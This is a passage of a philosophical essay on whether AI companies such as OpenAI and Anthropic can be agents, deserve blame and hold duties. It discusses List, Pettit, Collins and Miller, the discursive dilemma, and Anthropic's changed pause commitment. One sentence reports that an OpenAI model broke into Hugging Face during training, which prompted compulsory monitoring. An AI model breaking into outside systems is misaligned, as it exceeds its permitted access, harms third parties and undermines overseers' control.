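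The first premise is plausible for AI companies. List and Pettit illustrate it with a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier promises limit what it can consistently decide. OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026, when it suspected that Astra was Critical and its 2025 promises about such models became relevant. It decided to rewrite the rules. Whether or not that was right, the company had to deal with its earlier commitments, even if some of the people who made them had since left.

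The last step is weaker than the word "autonomous" suggests, because it does not show that the company has a source of judgment apart from its people and procedures. If the three reviewers vote on the conditions, anyone who knows their nine answers and the voting rule can work out that the company will release the model. The company's verdict depends entirely on those answers and the rule. It is independent only in that it need not match anyone's opinion on whether to release the model. That is still important, since an investigator who looked for the reviewer who wanted the release would not find one.

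### When the chief executive decides alone

The third step assumes that no single person settles the group's judgments. In the original theorem, anonymity rules out a dictator. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) discusses later results that state non-dictatorship as a separate requirement. Without a requirement of this kind, a group could easily stay consistent by copying the judgments of one consistent person.

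OpenAI's procedure comes close to an authority strategy, since the company's judgment about a release can simply be that of its chief executive or a designated person. List and Pettit recognised that such a strategy is implicit in many corporate bodies, where directors keep the organisation from contradicting itself and shareholders can still revolt. The theorem therefore does not show that OpenAI must ever hold a judgment about a release that its chief executive rejects. The board can reverse a decision, but that does not make the original decision a vote among equals.

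Anthropic avoids the dilemma in another way. If its two deciding officers must agree, the company has a unanimity rule, which gives up completeness because the company has no judgment when they disagree. The theorem is more relevant to Anthropic's board if its directors have equal votes. The directors might all want to reject a report that relies on a comparison with rivals, each for a different reason, even though a majority accepts every step in it.

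Pettit's route to autonomy thus works for a committee of equals but not for a company whose chief executive decides alone. Such a company could still be an agent, because the theorem supports one particular argument for group agency, and French's account doesn't require members to disagree. On that account, the organizational chart can have one person at the top, and her approval counts as the company's because of the position she holds and the procedure she followed.

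French's account fits less well when the same person makes the decisions and can change the rules those decisions must satisfy, as at OpenAI. It then makes less sense to say that the structure converts private reasons into corporate ones. The account fits Anthropic better on this point, because Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its policy.

Collins also does not rely on the theorem. She defines an organisation as a collective agent in which a large number of people fill the roles of a structure. The structure coordinates divided labour through rules and a hierarchy of command, and a collective decision procedure guides the organisation. "Large" means that the members do not all know one another, so they cannot meet and agree on every plan. She compares a structure to a recipe, which calls for an onion but not a particular one. Because her definition includes hierarchy, a company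 with a powerful chief executive can still qualify.

One of her reasons for thinking that organisations are real is that different individual acts can produce the same organisational event. Australia could permit a coal mine through legislation, a court ruling or the routine application of an existing policy, so Australia's permitting the mine cannot be identical to any one of these. An AI company's release could likewise result from approval by the chief executive or a deputy, or from an order by the board. But this argument proves only that there are group-level events. A traffic jam isn't an agent, even though many different combinations of drivers could produce the same one.

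Collins's argument from explanation is better. She imagines a civil servant who campaigns against the mine at weekends and helps to implement the permission during the week. Explaining what he does at work requires mentioning Australia's decision as well as his own opinions. Collins also argues that no individual can produce the permission alone, and that even a Prime Minister who tried would violate due process and so would not be acting as Prime Minister. That point doesn't apply well to OpenAI, whose rules let one person approve a release, though carrying out the release still takes a large organisation.

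But her civil servant has a counterpart in such a company. Suppose the chief executive approves a release on Friday and privately changes her mind on Saturday. On Sunday, an engineer who has always opposed the release is still preparing the servers, because the approval stands until someone with authority withdraws it. The company is now committed to a release that neither of them wants. Its position differs from that of the chief executive, the only person who could decide it, even though no one was outvoted and the theorem plays no part in explaining the difference. Similarly, a large company has settled positions on many smaller matters about which its chief executive has never had an opinion.

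How separate a company is from its leader also depends on whether it could survive losing the leader. Collins suggests asking how many changes of membership, and of what kinds, an organisation could survive. The more it could survive, the more reason there is to treat it as a separate entity. The board's failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 suggests that OpenAI depended on him much more than his formal position implied. It does not show that OpenAI and Altman were the same agent, since the staff threatened to leave, which would have damaged the company whatever happened to him.

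On French's and Collins's accounts, an AI company run by its chief executive is still an agent, but its judgments about releases will usually be hers. The main sign that the company is distinct from her is that those judgments persist and spread through the organisation after she has made them.

### Quinton's objection

In a 1975 passage that List quotes, the British philosopher Anthony Quinton called talk of group beliefs and attitudes "plainly metaphorical". In his view, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions is to say that all or most industrial workers are. By the same reasoning, "Anthropic judges the risk acceptable" would mean that most people at Anthropic do, or most of those whose judgment matters.

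List concedes that Quinton may be right about the working class, which has no procedure for making decisions. But for an organised group, translating claims about the group into claims about all or most of its members gives wrong results. If the three reviewers vote on the conditions, the company judges that it should release the model, although most of the reviewers do not. For a company with one decision-maker, Quinton could say that the sentence is shorthand for what the chief executive thinks. He would usually be right, but not on the Saturday after she changes her mind, when her view differs from the company's.

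A more careful follower of Quinton could say that "The company judges that it should release the model" means that its people accept certain rules, and that their votes or signatures amount to approval under those rules. This handles both cases, and the discursive dilemma doesn't refute it. But it gives up Quinton's claim that ascribing an attitude to a group is an indirect way of ascribing that attitude to its members. The remaining disagreement is about whether a group of people following rules can itself be an agent.

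List argues, by analogy with physics, that a group such as a company can be an agent. Scientists accept that certain forces are real because they cannot explain how things move without them. Likewise, he argues, economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with beliefs and goals. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have good reason, at least provisionally, to think it has that property. So we have good reason to think that some groups are agents.

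List does not give enough support for the premise that ascribing agency is indispensable. He cites the economic theory of the firm, which treats a company as a single profit-maximising agent, and models of the Cold War as a game between two rational players, though he admits that such explanations are "somewhat simplistic". Useful models often include things that nobody believes exist, such as frictionless surfaces. The ambitions of an AI company's chief executive may also explain more about why it released a model in a particular month than any goals of "the company" do. The premise is more convincing for conduct that continues while the people change. If Anthropic goes on publishing Risk Reports for years under new officers and drafters, an explanation that mentions only individuals would have to start over with each departure, and it would leave out what their actions had in common.

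## Whether a company can deserve blame

Something can be an agent without being fit for blame. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If someone lights a small fire under an apple tree in late autumn, the tree blossoms because it "thinks" spring has come. Ascribing beliefs and intentions to apple trees, chess programs and companies can be useful, but nobody blames the tree for blossoming at the wrong time. So even if OpenAI and Anthropic are agents distinct from their staff, a collectivist still has to show what makes them fit for blame.

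### Pettit's three conditions

Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) gives three conditions for holding any agent, whether a person or a group, responsible for a choice. The agent must face a choice between better and worse options, or right and wrong ones (value relevance). It must be able to understand how good or bad the options are and have access to the evidence it needs (value judgment). It must also have enough control to choose on the basis of those judgments (value sensitivity). An agent that wholly lacks the ability to judge or to act on its judgments is exempt from blame, as a small child is. An agent with only part of that ability may have an excuse, because doing better would have been hard but not impossible.

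Releasing a dangerous model is clearly a value-relevant choice. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, so competition evidently leaves some room to wait. This weakens the defense that a company had to release a model because its rivals would otherwise have overtaken it. Competitive pressure may still be a partial excuse, since a company that waits can lose ground.

A company can also make value judgments. List, whose conditions are close to Pettit's, sees no reason why an organisation could not have procedures for judging whether its choices are right or wrong. He adds that a corporation is no worse placed than an individual to find out how its actions are likely to affect others. Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports why the benefits of its models justify the risks, which requires a moral judgment as well as a technical one.

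OpenAI's rules are a harder case because they concern much larger disasters than an attack on one hospital, so the company could approve a model without forming any view about such an attack. This would not exempt it from blame, because Pettit's condition concerns what an agent is able to judge, and OpenAI could ask its advisers about smaller attacks at any time.

The article on corporate social responsibility objects that moral procedures are not enough. Engineers could program a robot to follow moral rules, and people might prefer being around it to being around an unprogrammed one, but the robot would not be regulating its own conduct. It would have no self-awareness or free will. The article argues that the same is true of a company with moral rules in its constitution.

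This is a fair objection to a company that only applies a fixed list of prohibitions. But AI companies also revise their rules and defend the revisions in public, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise about potentially catastrophic models. Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are "conversable" agents and that such agents are fit to be held responsible. Roughly, a conversable agent is one that others can reason with, and that can speak for itself and stand by what it says. For example, critics could remind OpenAI in August 2026 that it had promised to update its framework before any model became Critical. Those critics were talking to people at OpenAI, as an individualist will point out, but that leaves open whether those people were answering only for themselves.

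One test of value sensitivity is whether the company would have stopped a release if it had judged the risk too high. Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's decision to slow Astra suggest that such judgments sometimes change what these companies do. A company that approved every model it assessed could also pass this test, if none of the models was too dangerous, but outsiders would have little reason to believe that it did.

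### Whether individuals already have all the control

Critics of corporate blame concentrate on control. Pettit states their argument roughly as follows:

1. Whatever a group does, individuals do.
2. Individuals control what they do, including what they do on behalf of a group.
3. A group and its individual members cannot both control the same action.
4. Therefore, the group does not control what it does.

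Companies act through people. A model reaches customers only if someone approves it and someone else prepares the servers. Pettit accepts that these people control what they do, because he wants them to remain open to blame, but he rejects the claim that their control leaves the group with none.

Pettit's counterexample is a sealed flask of water that cracks when the water boils. One molecule strikes the glass where it gives way, so that molecule causes the crack. But the boiling causes it too, because at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. In his terms, the boiling "programs for" the crack and the molecule "implements" it. The two causes operate at different levels, so one does not rule out the other. Likewise, once a company has decided on a release, its procedures can make it almost certain that someone will prepare the servers, even if the engineer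 assigned to the work resigns.

The flask example is a good reply to the argument as stated. If causes at two levels can both produce the same event, the critic needs a reason why control should be different, and the argument doesn't contain one. But the example doesn't show that companies have the kind of control that blame requires, since boiling water explains the crack and doesn't deserve blame for it. List fills part of this gap. In his account, an agent controls its choice only if it had alternatives and its own intentional state made the difference, which rules out flukes such as spasms. He thinks a corporation's decision, formed through its procedures, can make the difference in this way.

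A more serious weakness is that chief executives, unlike molecules, are often not interchangeable. If OpenAI's chief executive had refused to approve a model, it would not have been released unless the board overruled or replaced him. The flask analogy therefore fits the engineers who carry out a decision better than the person who makes it. It would fit the executive in the invented hospital case if the company had dismissed her two predecessors for delaying launches and would have dismissed her as well, because the company's goals would then have made approval likely whoever held the job. Without such pressure, the company controls the release mainly through her, so blaming it for the approval adds little to blaming her.

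The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983) that agents are morally responsible only for acts in which they carry out their own intentions with their own bodies. He held that a company cannot meet this condition, because the supposed intention belongs to the organisation while the bodies belong to its employees. In *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), David Rönnegard also denies that companies have the right kind of intentions, and argues that they lack autonomy because each employee decides whether to carry out the company's plans.

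Velasquez's requirement is probably too strict. A general who orders a massacre is guilty of it even though other people fire the guns. Velasquez can reply that the general at least speaks the order himself, while a company has no body to speak with. That is correct, but it still leaves open whether an officer's approval can also be the company's act, as French held. A company can control its conduct without having power over any particular employee if it can easily find another who will do the work. Rönnegard's point about control is stronger when employees are hard to replace, as when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal. A company's share of the blame should therefore vary with how much control it has over its conduct.

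### A company that feels nothing

Amy Sepinwall, a legal scholar, makes a different objection in *Blame, Emotion, and the Corporation* (2017). She argues that a company is not a fit target for blame because blame calls for an emotional response, above all guilt, and a company has no emotions. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that guilt matters because of what it does. A guilty person recognises a wrong as her own, wants to make amends and becomes less likely to repeat it. They argue that a company can have states that function in the same way, even if it feels nothing.

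OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs after its model broke into Hugging Face. On Björnsson and Hess's view, this change could express something like guilt if the company made it because it recognised that it had done wrong, rather than only because it feared bad publicity. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive a company had, though the same is often true of individual people.

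List agrees that companies are not conscious. He argues that consciousness seems to require dense feedback like that in the human cortex, which organisations lack. He infers that companies do not matter for their own sake and have rights only where this serves people or perhaps animals. But he thinks companies can still deserve blame, because blame requires the ability to make and follow moral judgments, which he thinks an organisation can have without being conscious. If he is right, nobody wrongs a company by blaming it too harshly, but the blame may still be unfair to the people who work there.

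Miller (2021) raises a more practical version of the worry in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*. She argues that even if a company can reason about morality, it cannot feel moral pressure independently of its members. Somebody has to propose the reform and get it through. If everyone agrees that "the company" is to blame, each person may wait for somebody else to act. Blaming a company will therefore achieve little unless particular people there take the blame personally, or at least think it is their job to respond. The company may still deserve the blame, since an agent can deserve blame and be unmoved by it.

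### The ferry and the safety device

Pettit argues that blaming only the people in a company can leave a responsibility shortfall, with less individual blame than the harm seems to warrant. This is his main reply to the view that blaming the people is enough because a company can act only through them. *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?* (Szigeti 2014) quotes his phrase for the shortfall, a "deficit in the accounting books".

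His best-known example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge for Dover, killing almost two hundred people. The ship had sailed with its bow doors open. The crew member whose job was to close them was asleep, and the captain assumed they were shut. Managers ashore had earlier dismissed requests for a warning light on the bridge. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but, as List recounts, no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Because the law looked for a sufficiently guilty individual, the courts could not give any weight to the organisation's sloppiness.

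The ferry case is a good argument for changing the law but a weaker one for collectivism, because several people made serious mistakes and the failure to convict them does not show that they were morally innocent. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, also reports a doubt that the ferry case is typical, since standard examples involve groups with a clear organisational structure. Such disasters nevertheless remain central to the literature, and other writers have used the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the crash of an airliner into Mount Erebus.

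Pettit's other example is clearer because nobody in it makes an obvious mistake. Three workers who own a firm agree to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects against electrocution, but only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Like the three reviewers of the AI model, each worker rejects a different condition and so opposes the result. But the firm decides by majority vote on each condition, and each passes two to one, so it buys the device.

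Suppose the device turns out to be unnecessary and the workers' families, who needed the money, complain. Each worker can truthfully say that he was against buying it. Pettit argues that if the families have a legitimate complaint about a wrong, it has to be against the firm. The three reviewers are in the same position. They endorsed a model's tests, safeguards and security by majority vote, but all three opposed its release. If the model helps to kill someone, each can say that he thought the company should not release it.

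Pettit also argues that if only individuals could be responsible, people who wanted to do something harmful would have an incentive to form a company and arrange its decisions so that none of them deserved much blame. This is a good practical reason to hold companies responsible, but it does not show that they deserve blame, since society might have equally good reasons to make companies pay for harms that were nobody's fault.

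The shortfall doesn't show this either, and List calls it "wishful thinking" to expect a guilty group in every such case. Calling it a shortfall also assumes that blame ought to match harm, and there are many exceptions to that when individuals act alone. A driver who looks away for a second and kills a child deserves some blame, but much less than the death might seem to warrant, and nobody looks for a second culprit to make up the difference. Something similar may be true of companies that make a few small mistakes and have very bad luck.

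### Counting individual faults again

More ambitiously, individualists argue that a careful investigation would find enough individual fault to remove the shortfall. Miller gives the example of a car company considering a cheaper ignition switch. One engineer insists that the switch is unsafe, a second thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer is sure it is safe. Company policy requires them to vote and submit a single report, which the senior engineer writes. A design executive vouches for the switch based on this report, and the board defers to her and approves it by nine votes to one. The board later triples production. Staff continue to worry about the switch, but their doubts never reach the board, and six drivers die.

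Miller argues that people in powerful groups have stricter duties than people acting alone because their mistakes can do more damage. A driver can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a new part is dangerous, but a manufacturer buying a million such parts should expect about one to be dangerous. Although everyone seems to have done an ordinary job, by this standard the senior engineer should have reconsidered when his colleagues had doubts, and they should have raised those doubts outside the official channels. Miller also blames the people who set up a process with only three engineers, no dissenting opinions and no appeal. She calls their duty "caretaker" responsibility. In her view, groups are a little like children and cannot take full moral care by themselves, so people with the knowledge and authority to shape a group's rules must look after it.

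Her approach explains much of what went wrong in the hypothetical hospital case. Whoever designed the procedure, and perhaps the executive who relied on it, should have noticed that nobody had the job of attacking the filter. Given what the model could do, "I followed the process" would be a poor excuse for either of them.

List mentions a technical idea that supports this approach, the "harmonious" standard of conduct. A standard is harmonious if the people who meet it, however many there are, are guaranteed to produce the best outcome available to them. If everyone meets the accepted standard and disaster follows, the standard may be too lax, but raising it enough to remove every shortfall is probably impossible. An AI company might inherit a review process from people who left years ago, alter it a little after each launch, and end up with a gap that no single change created. Some of those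 involved may have been careless, but it would be harsh to insist that at least one of them was.

Szigeti accepts that some shortfalls of blame will seem to remain, but argues that they are not real. In his view, individuals are responsible if they did something culpable, and if nobody did, nobody is responsible. The victims may deserve compensation either way. His example is a university committee that awards tenure to a candidate he calls Ms Borderline. Separate majorities find her research, teaching and service excellent, although each member thinks that she falls short in one of the three and should not get tenure. A rival, Ms Secondbest, complains that no member supported the result. But if the committee had voted only on the result, Ms Borderline could have complained that a majority thought she met every requirement.

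Szigeti infers from the impossibility theorems that no voting rule can always avoid such complaints. He rejects the suggestion by some other individualists that the people who chose the committee's rule must be at fault, because those people had no better rule to choose.

This seems right about tenure but wrong about dangerous models, because releasing a dangerous model is worse than delaying a safe one. An AI company could require a majority for each condition and also a majority for the release itself. Under that rule, the three reviewers would have blocked the launch. The company would have found it awkward to explain why, and the rule would sometimes delay a safe model, but these problems are minor compared with deaths. The people who chose the rule also could not easily plead ignorance. The philosopher David Copp, whose version of the tenure case Szigeti criticises, stipulated that it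 happened before voting paradoxes were widely known, but AI companies in 2026 do not have that excuse. So someone may be to blame for the reviewers' release after all, and individualists can say so if they give up Szigeti's defence of the rule-makers.

In *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024), Lars Moen argues that Pettit's kind of case neglects the voters' strategic behaviour, through which they control the group's attitudes and so become responsible for what it does. In the reviewers' case, A thinks that the tests were not thorough but that the safeguards hold, B thinks that the safeguards will fail, and C accepts the safeguards. Any of the three could have stopped the release with a single false vote. For example, if A had joined B in voting against the safeguards, the group would have rejected the safeguards by two votes to one, and the company would not have released the model.

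This shows that the reviewers had more power than Pettit's description suggests. But to use that power, A would have had to predict the other votes and misreport her opinion of the safeguards, and a company that asks experts for honest findings can hardly blame them for being honest. She might deserve blame for something simpler, such as not telling anyone she thought the release was a mistake.

Miller also thinks that collective blame is unfair. She imagines an engineer at the car company who warns her superiors repeatedly, writes to the board, publishes a blog post about the switch and is demoted for it. If blame for the company passes to its members, she receives some of it. Miller argues that if collectivists make the members' share very light to avoid this unfairness, it will no longer pressure anyone to change the company.

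List's version of collectivism largely avoids this dilemma because it does not automatically pass blame on to members. He compares staff to parts of a body. A person's cerebellum contributes to her actions, but she is the one who acts. Likewise, the company's release is not the action of the tester who warned against it, although the people who enacted, authorised or organised it may be blameworthy for their own part. This does not resolve the other half of Miller's worry, that blame may not motivate anyone if it falls on no particular person.

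Neither side has won this argument outright. Individualists are right that many apparent shortfalls come from lazy investigation, and it would be foolish to blame "the company" before asking who designed the review and who ignored the warnings. The case for also blaming the company is strongest when the fault lies in an arrangement that has outlasted the people who made it, and the company could have recognised and corrected that fault. Pettit's conditions are then met, and the organisation explains what went wrong more than any of its current members do.

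List also proposes a way to prevent shortfalls. Society could require powerful organisations in high-stakes fields to show, before receiving a licence to operate, that they are fit to be held responsible. Under this rule, the ferry company should not have been allowed to run ferries if it was too disorganised to be a moral agent. An AI company would have to show, for instance, that it can gather evidence about a model's dangers, judge whether they are acceptable, and stop the release if they are not. The proposal is attractive because, without it, a company chaotic enough to fail Pettit's conditions would escape blame for that very reason.

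### A company built to make money

Founders and investors choose a company's goals before it makes any decisions. If they built it to seek profit, one might think it is less to blame for releasing a model too early, much as a person might be less to blame for values that someone else implanted.

Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, connect this question to a debate about individuals. Historicists think that whether people are responsible for an action depends partly on how they came to be as they are. In one standard example, a dean has brainwashers replace a philosopher's values so that she will work harder. Historicists say she is not responsible for what she then does, even if she now approves of it wholeheartedly. In another, a god instantly creates a normal adult with false memories and values she cannot shed. Historicists disagree about whether she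 is responsible for what she does. Structuralists think that only the agent's present psychology matters, so they would not directly excuse a company because of its origins.

Collins and de Haan point out that outsiders can impose an organisation's decision procedures and structure as well as its goals. In one of their examples, an organisation that has long prioritised worker safety, after careful reflection, enters involuntary administration through no fault of its own. They think organisations can remain responsible in some cases of outside design or takeover where existing versions of historicism would excuse them. They would revise historicism to allow for this rather than give up either historicism or group responsibility.

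For the leading AI companies, the excuse that outsiders implanted their goals is weak even on a historicist view. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-seeking arm a few years later, so its commercial aims are hard to attribute to strangers. Anthropic's trust gives it some protection from investors who want faster releases. Both companies have had years to examine their goals and have rewritten their safety rules more than once. Seeking profit also does not require a company to release a model behind a filter that no one has tried to break, and even the woman whom the god created could have acted against her values.

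A small subsidiary would have a better excuse if its parent set its targets, appointed its managers and forbade them to delay a launch. More of the blame would then belong to the parent or the people who run it, but the blame would not disappear.

### Blame for what AI systems do

In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Isaac Taylor argues that collective responsibility will be "of limited use" when no individual is responsible for what an autonomous machine does. Some philosophers hope that a group could be responsible in such cases, but Taylor finds that existing models of collective responsibility either do not apply to them or do not provide enough responsibility to remove the drawbacks of having nobody responsible.

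In a reply about military AI, Wood (2024) objects that some people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for its consequences. This does not cover every case, because a commander may reasonably deploy a system that then does something no one could have predicted. But Wood is right to distinguish the decision to use a machine from the machine's behaviour.

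Taylor's argument is about decisions that AI systems make, but people ordinarily decide whether to release a model. The company has a procedure for the decision, officers who approve it and at least some evidence about the risks, so his doubt about whether models of collective responsibility apply has much less force. His other doubt applies better here. The families of the dead patients may want someone to understand and regret their own actions, and even if the company is blameworthy, that may be a poor substitute.

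The two problems would merge if a company let an AI system assess a new model and approved whatever it recommended. The officers could still be to blame for relying on the system without good evidence that it was reliable. If they had such evidence and the system failed in a way no one could have foreseen, calling the company responsible would not make the failure anyone's fault.

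## Duties a company has that no employee has

In the invented hospital case, someone should have tried to break the filter before launch, but nobody had that job. A collectivist can say that the company itself had a duty to do it. Duties are forward-looking, so this claim does not depend on who deserved blame after the patients died. The main argument for it starts from the premise that a company can do things its employees cannot.

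### The argument from ability

Only moral agents can have duties to act, according to Collins, in *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties*, so the only groups that can have them are those with enough structure to be agents. Duties also seem to require ability. Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, imagines that kidnappers tie him to a chair and torture his friend in front of him. He desperately wants to help, but nobody could fairly hold him to account for failing to. With these two ideas, a collectivist can argue as follows:

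1. An agent can have a duty to do something only if it is able to do it.
2. A company can do some things that no member of its staff can do alone.
3. A company can recognise moral reasons for doing those things and act on them.
4. Therefore, a company can have duties that no member of its staff has.

The conclusion is modest, because being able to do something doesn't by itself give a company a duty to do it. An AI company could afford to buy a football club, but nobody thinks it ought to. A duty also needs a reason, such as a danger the company has created or a promise it has made. Pettit and List defend the third premise when they argue that companies are fit for blame.

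The word "alone" in the second premise leaves open the possibility that employees hold the duty jointly. Two people can lift a girder that neither could lift alone, and the duty to lift it might belong to them together. To show that a duty belongs to the company instead, a collectivist must identify a task that even the whole present staff could not carry out together.

Niels de Haan argues in *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020) that a group that is not an agent can be responsible for a wrong even when the only duties anyone violated were those of individuals, separately or shared. One of his cases involves a consequence that cannot be divided among the people who produced it. If he is right, we cannot infer from such a group's blame that the group itself had a duty. His argument does not cover companies, if they are agents, but it does cover an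 industry. The AI industry could be responsible for a reckless race without having had a duty, as a group, to prevent one.

### Holding back a model, testing for ten years, keeping a promise

OpenAI's chief executive can hold back a model by refusing to approve it, and Amodei stopped Anthropic's general release of new advanced models in November 2026. So the argument from ability does not show that the duty to hold back a dangerous model belongs only to the company. As a collectivist might point out, a chief executive has this power only because of his office, and would have no more control over the model than a customer if the board dismissed him. But a surgeon can't operate without a hospital either, and she still has duties to her patients. A duty to keep the model out of attackers' hands permanently is different, because the company has to guard it against thieves every day, which no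 executive can do alone.

Suppose a company has a duty to keep testing its models competently for ten years. If it published a Risk Report every three to six months, as Anthropic does, it would produce twenty to forty of them. No employee can ensure that competent testing continues for that long, because people resign, retire and change jobs. Dylan Scandinaro led OpenAI's Preparedness team for about half a year. Even the whole present staff could not ensure it together, because many of them will leave before the ten years are over. But the company can do so by hiring and training replacements, protecting the budget and keeping good records. Some of the skills involved also belong to a team more than to anyone in it. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic planned that for its most capable future models it would make its internal testers better at finding ways around safeguards than all the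 participants in its public reward program combined, which is the kind of work nobody did in the hospital case.

An individualist can reply that ten years of testing involves a series of individual duties, each held by whoever has the job at the time. But if the head of testing resigns and the company takes three months to find a successor, nobody holds that job's duty in the meantime, though testing is still needed. The individualist will say that the chief executive must fill the post, or the board if the chief executive has just left as well. There may always be someone further up who has a duty to act, but each of these people has it only because the company still has to test its models and somebody has to make sure it does.

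Promises are the collectivist's best example of a duty that a company has and no employee has. In Feinberg's example, a philosophy department still had a promise to keep after both of the members who had volunteered to carry it out were gone. Similarly, people who have left an AI company can no longer keep its promises, and people who joined last week never promised the public anything. If the duty has survived, the company is the only agent that both made the promise and can still keep it.

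### What the staff then owe

In *Group Duties*, Collins argues that when a company has a duty, its members acquire duties to use their roles to help the company fulfil it. If the company must test its models for ten years, the head of testing should train a deputy and write down the team's methods. The finance chief should protect the team's budget in a bad year, and the board should ask whether the team could continue without its three best people. An engineer who maintains the servers may have to do very little for the testing.

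Working out each person's part is harder than these examples suggest. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, warns that it is easy to get muddled when moving between collective and individual duties, and he treats dividing the work as partly a matter of justice. If ten people could each keep the records and nine of them refuse, it is unclear whether the tenth has to do a tenth of the work or all of it. An organised company, unlike a crowd, can usually avoid this question by giving someone the job. In the hospital case the company had not assigned the job, so its staff mainly had a duty to notice that nobody was attacking the filter and to tell someone who could assign the work.

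An individualist may object that the company's duty is only a collection of individual people's duties. Once we have listed what the head of testing, the finance chief and the directors ought to do, the company seems to have no further duty.

Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*, offers a way to concede part of this. He argues that collective obligations supervene on individual ones, which means roughly that a group's obligations cannot change unless some individuals' obligations change too. But he also argues that the group's obligation can give rise to the individual ones and explain them. On this view, the bundle of individual duties exists, and the company's duty explains why it contains those duties and not others.

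The objection that a company's duties are only the duties of its employees is sound for holding back a single model. If the chief executive must refuse to approve the model and the staff must warn him of the danger, adding that the company has a duty too explains nothing further. The objection is weaker for ten years of testing, because individual duties change with every resignation and only the company's task connects one year's duties to the next. It is weakest for promises. A tester hired in 2025 has some reason to help keep a promise from 2023, and the obvious explanation is that her employer made it.

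An individualist could still replace the company's duty with a rule that whoever holds an office must honour the commitments of earlier holders. The rule is a good one, but outsiders who rely on a company's promise often do not know who held which office when the company made it. They relied on the company, so the individualist has to mention the company to explain why the rule binds anyone. The two sides then agree about what each person should do and disagree only about whether the company itself also has the duty.

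### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's central commitment was to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

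Anthropic's promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards always had an exception, which the company later broadened. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces the change. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Yet in its log of changes, Anthropic described the October version as "maintaining our commitment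 not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which hold whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections, but some of the stronger ones it had planned, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, became recommendations. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could fit two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither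 promise applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and just one of its close rivals is careless, which seems at least as likely as either of those situations.

The company's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. Total risk depends on what several developers do, and if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the others would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Williams and Freund report two further reasons. Reaching a threshold could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause, so the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the highest levels of security are not currently achievable.

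Only Karnofsky's point about security is that the company could not do what it had promised. The company's main reason is a prediction about what would happen if it paused alone, and Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen". In February 2026 it could still have kept its promise to pause if necessary. It thought that keeping it might eventually make the world less safe. That can be a good reason to break a promise, but people who make a promise cannot normally release themselves from it just because they have thought of a good reason.

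Anthropic's best reply is that it had always presented the policy as a document it would revise, so a careful reader in 2023 was warned that the commitment might change. Williams and Freund accept that the commitment was conditional, but they think Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and failed to correct it. The log entry from October 2024 supports their view.

They mildly favour the change itself. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have been tempted to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. They prefer openly dropping a promise to keeping one that the company would not honour. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A pause would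 also have warned the public more convincingly than a Risk Report in which the company finds the danger unacceptable but justifies going ahead.

Even when a company is justified in changing a promise, it owes the people who relied on it notice, an explanation and some substitute for the assurance they lost. Some people may have taken jobs at Anthropic, or argued for laws based on its framework, partly because of the promise. Karnofsky published a detailed explanation, but it would not have been enough if he had written it only as a private citizen, because he had not made the promise himself. Anthropic's substitutes are the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, but the company largely assesses its own work in both. Williams and Freund suggest that it could also have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals. Anthropic could easily have kept that promise whatever its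 rivals did, and doing so would have helped to guarantee ten years of competent testing.

Amodei was Anthropic's chief executive in both 2023 and 2026, so at least one of the people who made the promise was still there. But if he had left in 2024, his successor would have faced the same question about what the company owed, and Amodei would have had no power to answer it.

### Whether a company can slow down alone

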